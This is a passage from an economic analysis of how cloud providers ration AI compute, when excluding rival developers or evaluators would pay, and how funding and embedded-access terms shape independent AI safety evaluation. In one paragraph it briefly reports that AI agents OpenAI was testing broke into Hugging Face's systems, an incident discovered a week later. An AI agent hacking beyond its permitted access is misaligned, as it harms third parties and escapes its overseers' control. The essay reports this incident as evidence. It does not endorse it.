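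These remarks come closer to a stated motive than anything in the FTC study. I still wouldn't call it a motive to exclude, because keeping chips to improve your own product is normal competition. It would be exclusion if Microsoft left chips idle, or put them to some nearly worthless use, to keep them from a rival. Microsoft would be unlikely to admit that on an earnings call.

The same order of priority seems to have lasted into the summer. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Business Insider report in which Microsoft executives said compute was so short that Copilot came before Azure customers, even as the company raised its cloud sales quotas by 30%.

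On Microsoft's next annual results call, on 29 July 2026, Hood described a "relatively extreme moment" in which demand exceeded supply. When engineers got more work out of existing machines, the company "quickly monetized" the extra capacity. This is some evidence that Microsoft didn't have large amounts of idle capacity, but the company wants investors to believe demand is strong, and a cluster could still have been idle on a particular day. Hood also pointed to prices in the spot market, where customers rent capacity at short notice without a long contract, and where an evaluator with a two-week project would probably look.

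Microsoft did not withhold computing power from its cloud customers as a group. Azure's growth rose to 43% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecast about 45% for the third. Some of the growth came from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's own product, but figures like these would be unlikely if Microsoft were holding back capacity generally. The figures don't show how Microsoft treated any single customer.

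Much of the new capacity never reaches the open market. In January, Hood told analysts that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful lives, and that its largest customers had taken some for their entire useful lives. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the company's $625 billion backlog of signed business. The start-ups of 2023 lost out because they could not make long commitments, and contracts of this length leave even less capacity for anyone who needs chips for only two weeks.

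### Shortage inside the companies

Cloud providers' own teams also run short of compute, so shortages are not only an excuse to turn rivals away. *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (Hale, 2026) reports that Microsoft turned to Amazon's cloud for more capacity for GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, because demand from AI had outgrown what Azure could provide. Microsoft would not willingly pay its biggest cloud rival to run one of its best-known products if it had enough capacity of its own. However, GitHub also needs many ordinary servers, so this does not prove a shortage of accelerators in particular.

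Google has limited computing power even for its most sought-after researchers. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who had left to start a company, and put him to work on projects including Gemini. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that less than two years later Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut its compute in favour of another project. Soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. If Google will refuse compute to Shazeer, its refusal to give compute to an academic or a small auditor is weak evidence that it is hostile to them.

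Relationships also help people get chips in other ways. Clark and colleagues found venture-capital firms advertising access to accelerators to attract start-ups, but this is little help to an auditor or university laboratory that no such firm would fund. They also describe San Francisco Compute, which inspects data centres and rents out their capacity. Its chief technology officer travels the world looking for compute in overlooked places. Some capacity evidently exists outside the largest providers, but finding it takes time and staff.

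Developers also ration compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand has historically exceeded capacity. The pool is not perfectly interchangeable, since Anthropic also warns that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

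Most evaluators need queries to a closed model, so how developers allocate their own chips matters more to them than what Microsoft does with Azure. When Anthropic gives an evaluator free tokens, the model runs on chips that could have served a paying customer or one of its own researchers. A developer with no objection to an audit might still offer a low rate limit and a short deadline because it has no spare chips, but one that feared the results could offer the same terms and blame the shortage.

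### Exclusion of rivals and of evaluators

Microsoft rations computing power between itself and outsiders, and its finance chief has described the order in which it does so. It is fairly safe to infer that Google and Amazon do the same, since both run large businesses of their own on the chips they rent out, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that either might put its own needs first. The Shazeer episode involved a choice between two Google projects, so it is not direct evidence of how Google treats its cloud customers.

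There is much less evidence of deliberate exclusion. Neither the FTC study nor Microsoft's remarks identify a customer that a provider refused for being a competitor, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supply Anthropic, whose models compete with theirs. But Anthropic's case is only weak reassurance for a small developer, because a provider with other customers waiting would lose little by refusing a small one.

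None of these documents records a cloud provider excluding an evaluator, but they would probably not mention it even if it had happened. The FTC asked about deals with developers, investors ask about revenue, and a request for 64 chips is too small to come up in either setting. To find out whether this has happened, an investigator would have to use the providers' booking records to compare how long evaluators and similar small customers waited for the same chips.

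The evidence does support the weaker claim that evaluators can lose out in a shortage without being deliberately excluded. An evaluator may have little money, no long-term contract and no investor with chips to offer, and may need the compute within weeks. These disadvantages can put it behind other customers under every method of rationing. A rule against discriminating against evaluators would not help in that case, because the provider would already be treating the evaluator like any other small customer.

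## When a cloud provider gains by excluding a rival developer

A cloud provider that turns away an AI developer gives up the rent on its chips. But if the developer's model competes with the provider's own, some of the developer's customers may switch to the provider's, and the profit on those customers could exceed the rent. Economists call this kind of exclusion foreclosure, which Rey and Tirole (2007) define in *A Primer on Foreclosure* as using market power in one market to restrict output in another. A cloud provider would be using its power over compute to restrict the supply of competing AI models.

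### The Chicago argument

From the 1950s onwards, economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist usually gains nothing by shutting out the firms that buy from it. They reasoned that a final product yields only one monopoly profit, and that the monopolist can collect all of it through the price of its input. Robert Bork made the argument famous in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978).

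Suppose a single provider owns all the compute, and customers will pay $100 for a certain AI service. The service takes compute that costs the provider $30, plus $20 of other work. If the provider makes the service itself, it earns $50. If a rival makes it instead, the provider can charge the rival $80 for the compute. The rival spends another $20, sells the service for $100 and breaks even, and the provider again earns $50. A more efficient rival might need only $10 of other work. The provider could then charge $90 for the compute and earn $60, so it would lose $10 by shutting this rival out.

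On this view a monopolist wants the best developers as its customers, and when it refuses one there is probably an innocent explanation. The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The provider has a monopoly, and knows how much the rival can afford.
- No law or contract limits what it can charge.
- The rival cannot use less compute when the price goes up.
- The provider can keep its promises to each customer.
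- The rival does not threaten any of the provider's other businesses.

The cloud market does not meet the first of these conditions. Amazon, the largest provider, has 26% of cloud spending, so it cannot charge a developer $80 if Google would charge $50. It therefore cannot collect all the profit on AI models through what it charges for computing power, and has to sell its own models to get the rest. A long contract at a fixed price has the same effect, because the provider cannot raise the price if the rival succeeds.

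The last assumption failed in the American case against Microsoft over web browsers, which Slawson recounts in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*. Microsoft feared that programmers would start writing software for Netscape's browser instead of for Windows, and that people would then have less reason to buy Windows. So it made computer manufacturers accept terms that kept Netscape out, and an appeals court ruled those terms illegal. Google could have a similar motive, since a rival's chatbot may take users from Google's search engine as well as from Gemini.

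### Raising a rival's costs

A company can profit from harming a rival without driving it out of business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rival gives up. Raising a rival's costs can increase profits immediately because the rival has to charge more or produce less, so the company can win some of its customers or raise its own price.

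Slawson gives the example of Alcoa, an aluminium producer that the US government accused of buying more bauxite and water power than it needed so that competitors would go without. A cloud provider would do the equivalent today by reserving more accelerators than it could use in order to raise the rent for everyone else.

Ordinary competition raises rivals' costs too. When Microsoft keeps chips for Copilot, other Azure customers may have to pay more, but Copilot also gets better. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) would therefore condemn conduct only if it puts rivals at a cost disadvantage large enough to let the company raise its own prices. In a shorter article, they first ask whether the conduct significantly raises competitors' costs and, if it does, whether that gives the company power over price. Wesley Liebeler, a law professor, replied that their test gave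 too little weight to efficiency, because it would count cost savings only in extreme cases and only if they lowered prices directly.

Many complaints about compute would probably fail at the second step. A provider that hindered one small developer could not raise the price of its own model, because its customers could still go to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If it hindered both OpenAI and Anthropic, it might be able to raise its price.

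Worse service can raise a rival's costs as effectively as a higher price. A provider could give the rival older chips, deliver new ones late, or take longer to repair its machines. The provider still collects its fees, and the rival may not be able to tell whether the worse service is deliberate.

### A supplier that cannot keep its promises

*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole, 1990) showed that even a true monopolist may be unable to collect its profit through the price of the input it sells, because its customers don't trust it.

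Suppose a provider sells compute to two developers of the same AI service, and ignore all costs. One unit of compute makes one unit of the service. The service sells for $12 minus $1 for every unit on the market, so 6 units would sell at $6 each and 8 units at $4 each. The most anyone can earn from this market is $36, by selling 6 units. The provider would therefore like to sell each developer 3 units for $18.

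But once one developer has signed, the provider can make a private deal with the other. If it sells the other developer 4.5 units instead of 3, the price of the service falls to $4.50. That developer takes in $20.25, so the provider can charge it up to $2.25 more than before. The developer that signed for $18 now takes in only $13.50. A sensible developer would anticipate this and refuse to pay $18. The provider ends up selling each developer 4 units for $16, earning $32 in total, because at that quantity it can no longer gain from a private deal.

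If the provider builds the service itself and supplies nobody else, it earns the full $36. The provider gains $4 by excluding the rival, and customers pay $6 for the service instead of $4.

A shortage of compute weakens this motive. A provider with room for only 6 units cannot oversell, so developers have less reason to distrust it. The motive would return once supply caught up with demand. A rule requiring equal treatment of all customers might also solve the provider's problem by banning the private deal. Customers could then pay $6 without any developer being excluded.

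### Ability, incentive and effect

Under its 2008 guidelines on mergers between firms at different stages of production, the European Commission applies this theory by asking whether the merged firm could cut off its rivals, whether it would have an incentive to, and whether customers would suffer. The UK authority uses much the same test.

A provider's ability to exclude a rival depends on what else the rival can buy. According to Slawson, the US draft merger guidelines of 2023 would have presumed harm when a supplier controlled at least half of an input that rivals needed. No cloud provider receives close to half of all cloud spending, but one could easily control more than half of the large clusters available in a given month.

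The case for worrying about exclusion was strong when Nvidia tried to buy Arm, which designs processors and licenses the designs to much of the chip industry, including Nvidia's competitors. According to *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024), the Federal Trade Commission's main argument was that Nvidia could cut those competitors off from Arm's technology. Nvidia abandoned the deal. A company that has built its products around Arm's designs would need years to replace them, but a developer can switch clouds faster if other clouds have spare capacity.

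For incentive, authorities compare two amounts. Exclusion pays if

profit lost on the input < sales diverted to the provider × margin on those sales

The test of effect is whether customers end up with higher prices or worse products. A rival may lose a lot of business without harm to customers if enough other developers remain.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a rival rents 100,000 accelerators for a year, and the provider makes a margin of $1 an hour on each.

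100,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours × $1 = $876 million

Without these chips, the rival loses $4 billion of sales. The provider gains 20% of those sales, or $800 million, through its own model and earns a 50% margin on them.

$4 billion × 20% × 50% = $400 million

If the chips then stand idle, the provider gives up $876 million to gain $400 million. If a shortage lets the provider rent them to someone else immediately at the same price, it gives up nothing. If the rival replaces 90% of the lost compute elsewhere, it loses only a tenth as many sales, and the provider's gain falls to $40 million.

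| What happens to the chips | Compute the rival replaces | Rental profit lost | Profit on diverted sales | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stand idle | None | $876 million | $400 million | −$476 million |
| They stand idle | 90% | $876 million | $40 million | −$836 million |
| New tenants take them at once | None | $0 | $400 million | +$400 million |
| New tenants take them at once | 90% | $0 | $40 million | +$40 million |

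Finding new tenants for the chips takes time. If the rival can't replace any of the computing power it loses, the provider gains from exclusion as long as it rents the chips out again within about 167 days. That limit falls to 17 days if the rival can replace 90%.

A chip shortage makes exclusion more profitable because the provider can easily find new tenants and the rival struggles to replace the chips it lost. The situation in the table's bottom row is therefore unlikely to last, since a market tight enough for the provider to rent out 100,000 chips at once would rarely have 90,000 others free for the rival. When chips are plentiful, the provider's result is closer to the row with the $836 million loss.

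The calculation changes if the provider keeps the rival as a customer but gives it worse service. Suppose the provider delays repairs and the rival loses $500 million of sales as a result, but still pays its full rent. Using the same 20% and 50% as before, the provider gains $50 million. If the rival finds out and moves elsewhere, leaving the chips idle for a year, the provider loses $876 million. The delays are therefore worth the risk only if the chance of that is below about 5%. In a severe shortage, the rival has nowhere to go, and even if it does leave, another customer will take the chips.

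The 20% is the least certain number in the example. If the chips sat idle, the provider would need to capture nearly 44% of the rival's lost sales for exclusion to pay. The calculation also covers only one year. A developer that misses a generation of models might stay behind for longer, which would add to the provider's gain. But the provider could be sued, and its other customers might get worried and leave.

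### SpaceX and its competitors

SpaceX, which builds the Grok models, seems able to cut off a competitor at little cost to itself. In June 2026 its prospectus described contracts to rent about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google also rents from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month until June 2029, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026).

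The same month, SpaceX wrote to the US securities regulator to explain why it had not filed its Anthropic contracts. If the contracts ended, SpaceX wrote, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). That would put SpaceX in the half of the table where excluding a rival is profitable. But its lawyers were arguing that the company did not depend on Anthropic, so they had strong reason to make new customers sound easy to find.

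SpaceX could have given Anthropic 90 days' notice from about August. Instead, by October the two companies had agreed on a monthly price about two and a half times as high once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and had moved the earliest date for giving notice to January 2027. SpaceX probably would not have agreed to sell Anthropic more compute if it wanted to deprive the company of it.

A rough calculation suggests that SpaceX would profit from cutting off Anthropic only if the machines didn't sit empty for long. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, as Forlini reports, or about $46 billion a year. Suppose that losing SpaceX's chips cost Anthropic half its sales, that 20% of the lost sales went to Grok, and that SpaceX made a 50% profit margin on them. SpaceX would gain about $2.3 billion a year. At full delivery Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month, so one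 month of empty machines would more than cancel the gain. Anthropic's revenue has been growing fast, but even if it doubled, a year's gain would cover only about six weeks of lost payments.

SpaceX may also have had no better use for some of the chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out the site after running into delays and mismatched chips when connecting it to its other data centres. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, rent from the two companies brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk had told engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired. This is close to the Chicago argument's prediction that a supplier with a weaker model earns more by renting to a stronger developer.

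Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suggests that the deals were partly meant to improve SpaceX's accounts before it sold shares to the public. Alderson also credits a real shortage and SpaceX's skill at building data centres. None of these reasons is permanent. Musk asked for a short contract because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. An improved Grok would give SpaceX a better use for the chips and more to gain if Anthropic lost customers.

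Musk has promised not to hurt Anthropic by cutting it off. 中财网's *马斯克力赞Anthropic AI领先 承诺不中断巨额算力供应* (2026) reports that he cited his record, saying Tesla had opened its patents and charging network to competitors and SpaceX had not raised prices or imposed unfair terms when it faced competing satellite projects. The satellite case is a fair comparison because SpaceX sells launches to companies that compete with its own satellite service. But his promise on social media is not binding, and the contract still lets SpaceX withdraw.

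The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks SpaceX will use its exit clause to make money. He argues that in a tighter market SpaceX could cancel its contract with Anthropic and offer it again at two or three times the price, leaving Anthropic almost no choice (凤凰网, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议*, 2026). Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became cheap.

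In this case, the supplier would collect its profit through the price, as in the Chicago argument, and keep Anthropic as a customer. The price could still raise Anthropic's costs enough to weaken it against Grok. But there is a limit to how high the price could go, since three times the full-delivery price would be about $28 billion a quarter, well over twice Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

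### Why Google supplies Anthropic

Google is a harder test of the theory than SpaceX, because Gemini competes much more closely with Claude than Grok does. Customers who left Anthropic might well choose Gemini, and Google has its own uses for the chips. Yet Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). A further agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom covers 5 gigawatts, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Amazon has agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts.

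Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic is part of the explanation, because Google would bear a share of Anthropic's losses. If the rival in the worked example also earns 50% on its sales, losing $4 billion of sales would reduce its profit by $2 billion, and Google's share of that loss would be $268 million. Google's gain from exclusion would then fall from $400 million to $132 million. Amazon's 14.6% stake would reduce the gain to $108 million, and a 20% stake would eliminate it.

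Anthropic's share price matters even more to Amazon than a single year's profit. Anthropic's valuation grew almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and early June 2026, to $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so a 0.25% fall in the share price would cost Amazon about $400 million, as much as the best case in the table.

Slawson argues that a supplier's stake in Anthropic gives it more reason to turn away Anthropic's rivals. If Amazon cut off a rival that then lost $4 billion in sales, and 30% of those sales went to Anthropic at a 50% margin, Amazon's share of the extra profit would be about $88 million. That is much less than the $876 million in rent Amazon would lose, but it would matter in a shortage, when Amazon could rent the chips to someone else.

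Revenue is a simpler reason, since few other customers could commit to spending as much as Anthropic has. Having Anthropic as a customer probably also helps Google's chip business. Designing a chip costs much the same however many Google makes, and a large outside customer shows other buyers that TPUs are a real alternative to Nvidia's chips. Amazon has the same interest in finding large customers for its Trainium chips.

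Google alone could not cut Anthropic off from compute, because Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX also supply it. If Google refused, it would lose revenue to those competitors. The providers might profit as a group from excluding Anthropic, but each would do better by supplying it while the others refused. They would need an agreement to make sure they all refused, which would be illegal almost everywhere.

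Anthropic works to keep these alternatives open. According to Forlini, it spent years building software to move work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. It has also begun leasing its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. In terms of the example, Anthropic is paying to raise the share of compute it could replace. It still warns investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and use that insight to compete, which they could do without withholding chips.

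Smaller developers have fewer alternatives, but a provider also has less to gain from excluding them. A start-up with 500 accelerators earns the provider about $4.4 million a year at the same $1 margin. If the start-up lost $20 million of sales, the provider would gain $2 million, which is too little to justify risking a lawsuit. A provider might still want to stop a start-up before it became a major rival like Anthropic. The large supply deals are not evidence against this, because they would not include a start-up that a provider had turned away.

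### The British merger inquiries

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several of these partnerships under its merger review powers. It could have tested whether a stake in a developer gave a cloud provider the ability and incentive to exclude others, but most of its reviews ended before that stage.

| Partnership | When the CMA closed its inquiry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | No realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
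| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | The deal did not qualify for review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | The deal did not qualify for review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | The deal did not qualify for review |

Amazon's deal fell below the thresholds for turnover and market share. The CMA concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic's policies, and that Microsoft already had some influence over OpenAI but had not acquired control. The European Commission also found that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger.

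Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, read too much into these inquiries when they cite them as a sign that authorities have generally found no problem that justified stepping in. An authority that lacks the power to review a deal has not cleared it. The CMA decided only the Inflection case on its merits, and that case offers little evidence about access to chips because it concerned Microsoft's hiring of most of a small developer's staff. The inquiries also ended before the supply contracts reached their present size. Anthropic has grown so much since then that a deal like Amazon's might now pass the turnover threshold.

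### Compute neutrality or patience

Meyers and Bourreau wrote their report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, as did the French and Belgian telecoms regulators. Meyers and Bourreau advise authorities to watch partnerships closely, especially for exclusivity clauses, and to be cautious about intervening before a problem appears. They accept new obligations if these are narrowly targeted, and they support the EU's ban on the fees cloud providers charge customers to move their data out. They also note that the problems authorities had identified by then concerned how the market might develop.

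Meyers and Bourreau accept that companies favour their own products, but argue that this does little harm while customers have good alternatives. Much of their case rests on the number of suppliers. Developers often spread their work over several clouds, specialists such as CoreWeave are growing, and Nvidia supports these specialists so that it doesn't depend on a few huge customers. OpenAI's deals with Oracle and CoreWeave, after years of relying almost exclusively on Microsoft, support this argument.

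The claim that costs are moving away from training is less true of frontier developers. Anthropic, for example, still spends far more on computing for research than on serving customers. The argument that an excluded developer can turn to other suppliers is weakest in a shortage like the present one, when those suppliers may have no computing power to rent out.

Slawson wants the law to impose what he calls compute neutrality. A supplier would have to act in the interest of its compute business, renting to whoever paid the most, and ignore the effect on any models it owned or had invested in. In the formula, it would disregard the profit on diverted sales.

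The rule is clear when a provider chooses between two outside customers, but much less clear when the provider wants the chips itself. Slawson imagines Microsoft cutting off competing developers and giving the chips to its own model, which then barely improves. Microsoft could say it was trying to build a better product, and that would be hard to disprove in court. If the rule forced Microsoft to rent out every chip that would earn more from a customer this year than from Copilot, it would also punish investment in products that take several years to pay off.

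So he proposes that developers report to regulators how much compute they used in training and how their models performed in tests. A provider that kept adding compute to a model long after it had stopped improving, while refusing paying customers, would attract attention. This would be useful evidence but not proof, since failed experiments are normal in research. He would also have authorities treat a supplier's minority stake in a developer much like a merger. That would close the gap that ended the CMA's inquiries, but it could discourage the investments that give Amazon and Google a reason to keep supplying Anthropic.

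The record so far supports Meyers and Bourreau, since the providers with the most to gain from excluding Anthropic have instead competed to supply it. The best argument against waiting is that legal cases are slow. A contract like SpaceX's can end on 90 days' notice, whereas the US government's case against Google over internet search took almost four years to reach a ruling on whether Google had broken the law. A developer that lost its compute could be several generations behind by then. This is a good reason to let authorities require a provider to keep supplying a developer while they investigate a complaint, which would be a much smaller step than requiring every provider to be neutral in advance.

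## Why the incentives differ for auditors and safety researchers

A cloud provider might win customers by cutting off a rival developer's access to computing power, but not by cutting off an auditor's, because an auditor has no model to sell. Any motive for refusing an auditor must come from what the auditor might publish. A report of a dangerous fault could reduce sales of the tested model, while a clean report could increase them.

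Academic safety researchers pose even less of a threat to developers. Many develop methods that developers can use for free, and developers have little to fear from a study of someone else's open-weight model. When computing power is scarce, cloud companies that build their own models are more likely to neglect these researchers than to be hostile to them.

### Why a developer might invite inspection

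In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their products even when no law makes them. Suppose models are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, spread evenly over that range. Each developer knows what its own model is worth, and an auditor can prove it at no cost. If no developer invited an audit, buyers would pay the average, $50, so every developer with a model worth more than $50 would gain from an audit. Buyers would then realise that the untested models were worth only $25 on average, and developers with models worth more than $25 would invite auditors too. This continues until only the worst model goes untested, and buyers treat a refusal as proof of a bad product.

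Developers invite some inspection. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, including tests of GPT-5 that covered deception and hacking. But the argument depends on several conditions that AI often doesn't meet.

Testing has to be cheap for the developer. Suppose staff time, a delayed launch and the risk of leaked secrets make an audit cost the equivalent of $10 on the same scale. Models worth less than $20 then stay untested, because they sell for $10 without an audit and would net less with one. If an audit costs $50, no developer invites one.

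Buyers have to notice when a result is missing. If half of them believe published results but keep paying $50 for any untested model, the worst third of developers won't publish theirs. Developers also have no reason to pay for a thorough audit if buyers can't tell it from a superficial one.

Buyers have a financial reason to pay for a safer model only if the harm would fall on them. A company that buys a coding assistant loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger write malware, so it may not pay extra for a model that refuses to. Some models have no buyers. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

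Finally, the developer has to know what an audit would find. If it hasn't looked for a fault, it can honestly say it knows of none. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened.

Developers will therefore probably welcome tests of qualities that customers value and can check, and be less keen on tests for dangers to people other than their customers.

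### One provider and two evaluators

A cloud provider that has its own model might rent chips to two evaluators, Ash, who is testing the provider's model, and Birch, who is testing a rival's. Each wants 64 accelerators for two weeks. At a margin of $1 per accelerator per hour, each rental would earn the provider about $21,500.

Suppose each test has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault. Finding one would cost the tested model $100 million in sales, while a clean result would add $10 million. The provider earns a 50% margin on its own model. If the rival loses sales, a fifth of them go to the provider, and if the rival gains sales, a fifth of them come from the provider.

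| Result | Effect of Ash's test on the provider's profit | Effect of Birch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Serious fault (20% chance) | −$50 million | +$10 million |
| Clean result (80% chance) | +$5 million | −$1 million |
| Average | −$6 million | +$1.2 million |

The provider would rather serve Birch. The rent it would lose by refusing Ash is trivial by comparison, so Ash lacks the protection that a customer like Anthropic gets from its large bill.

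The preference reverses if the provider is confident in its model. If a clean result added $30 million of sales instead of $10 million, Ash's test would be worth $2 million to the provider on average, and Birch's would cost it $400,000. A provider with a 20% stake in the rival would not care what Birch found.

Ash can try other cloud providers. If there is a 5% chance that Ash finds no chips anywhere, refusing to rent to Ash is worth about $300,000 to the provider, minus the damage to its reputation if Ash tells the press. If the model isn't on sale yet, withholding it would raise the $300,000 to the full $6 million.

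A rule that gave both evaluators the same quota could still favour Birch. Suppose each gets 2 billion tokens to spend on models in the provider's cloud. The rival's model uses 2 million tokens per attempt, so Birch can run 200 tasks five times each. The provider's model reasons for longer and uses 8 million, so Ash can run only 50 tasks five times each. With the variances assumed in the earlier costing of an evaluation, Ash's standard error would be 5.5 percentage points and Birch's 2.7. The provider could also deliver Birch's tokens before the rival's launch but deliver Ash's only after its own model had launched. An inspector who compared only the quotas would miss both problems. It would be better to check whether each evaluator finished its planned test in time.

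Evaluators can also have ties to a competitor of the company they test. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its safety work from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

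### What companies give outside researchers

A cloud provider can influence the evidence on AI risks by giving some researchers extra computing power, as well as by refusing access to others. For example, it could give one research group the normal quota and another ten times as much. If it gave credits mainly to researchers whose questions suited its interests, the public would get many studies of some risks and few of others, even if every study was honest.

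The standing programmes for outsiders have been small. In its July 2025 AI safety index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reported that Anthropic gave safety researchers $1,000 in API credits, and sometimes more, while OpenAI gave up to $1,000. Both applied their standard usage policies. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 pays for only 50 attempts at an agent task that uses 2 million tokens. The institute listed only mentoring at Google DeepMind, and neither mentoring nor funding at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. However, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had published the weights of their frontier models, which can be worth far more than $1,000 to a researcher who has chips to run them.

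In 2026, companies began offering much more to a few chosen outsiders. In April, OpenAI announced a fellowship that gives independent researchers funding and mentorship, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Safety Fellowships as Reasoning Transparency Window Closes*. Companies offer the most to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company.

| Evaluator | Host | What the evaluator gets | Publication |
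|---|---|---|---|
| METR (six staff) | Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research (six staff) | OpenAI, for four months | Limited access to training, evaluations and internal deployment | Apollo can describe the limits on its work |
| Transluce | OpenAI, for six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, with compute paid for by OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

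The METR terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the Apollo terms from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

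OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is reasonable for a security hole, but a developer could also use it to launch a product before the problems become public.

The pilots have already disappointed some researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

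Apollo could make that complaint because its agreement lets it describe the limits on its work. Customers can only hold a refusal against a developer if they hear about it, so this right helps restore the pressure that Grossman and Milgrom described. METR had no such right when it first worked with developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was done under non-disclosure agreements and should not be called an audit.

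### Cash, donations and free credits

Evaluators disagree about whose money they can take, but several accept free compute. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies. Its rule on donations used to be looser. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from developers' staff, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. She conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing the free access that several developers provided even when METR was not evaluating their models.

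AVERI, an institute that works on auditing frontier AI, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives. It does accept API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). With six donors, AVERI depends less on any one of them for general research. Having several donors helps less when AVERI wants to audit a particular company, since credits for Claude are no use for testing Gemini.

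Transluce is more permissive about funding and more open about the amounts. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows funding from developers and their staff, and requires researchers to disclose any compute credits they use. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. By November 2026 it had not done any paid evaluations.

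Apollo Research has taken a more commercial route. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It cited growing market demand for its evaluations and research, and set up a team to sell safety products such as software for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It says new governance rules will protect its mission. Still, a company that hopes to sell to AI developers has more to lose by offending them than a charity that takes no money from them.

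The line between cash and credits is less clear than these policies suggest. Credits cannot pay salaries, but they leave an evaluator with more cash for salaries if it would otherwise have bought the tokens. Credits for a single test create less dependence than the continuing free access that Barnes described, because an evaluator that loses continuing access may also have to stop unrelated research.

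### The Hugging Face investigation

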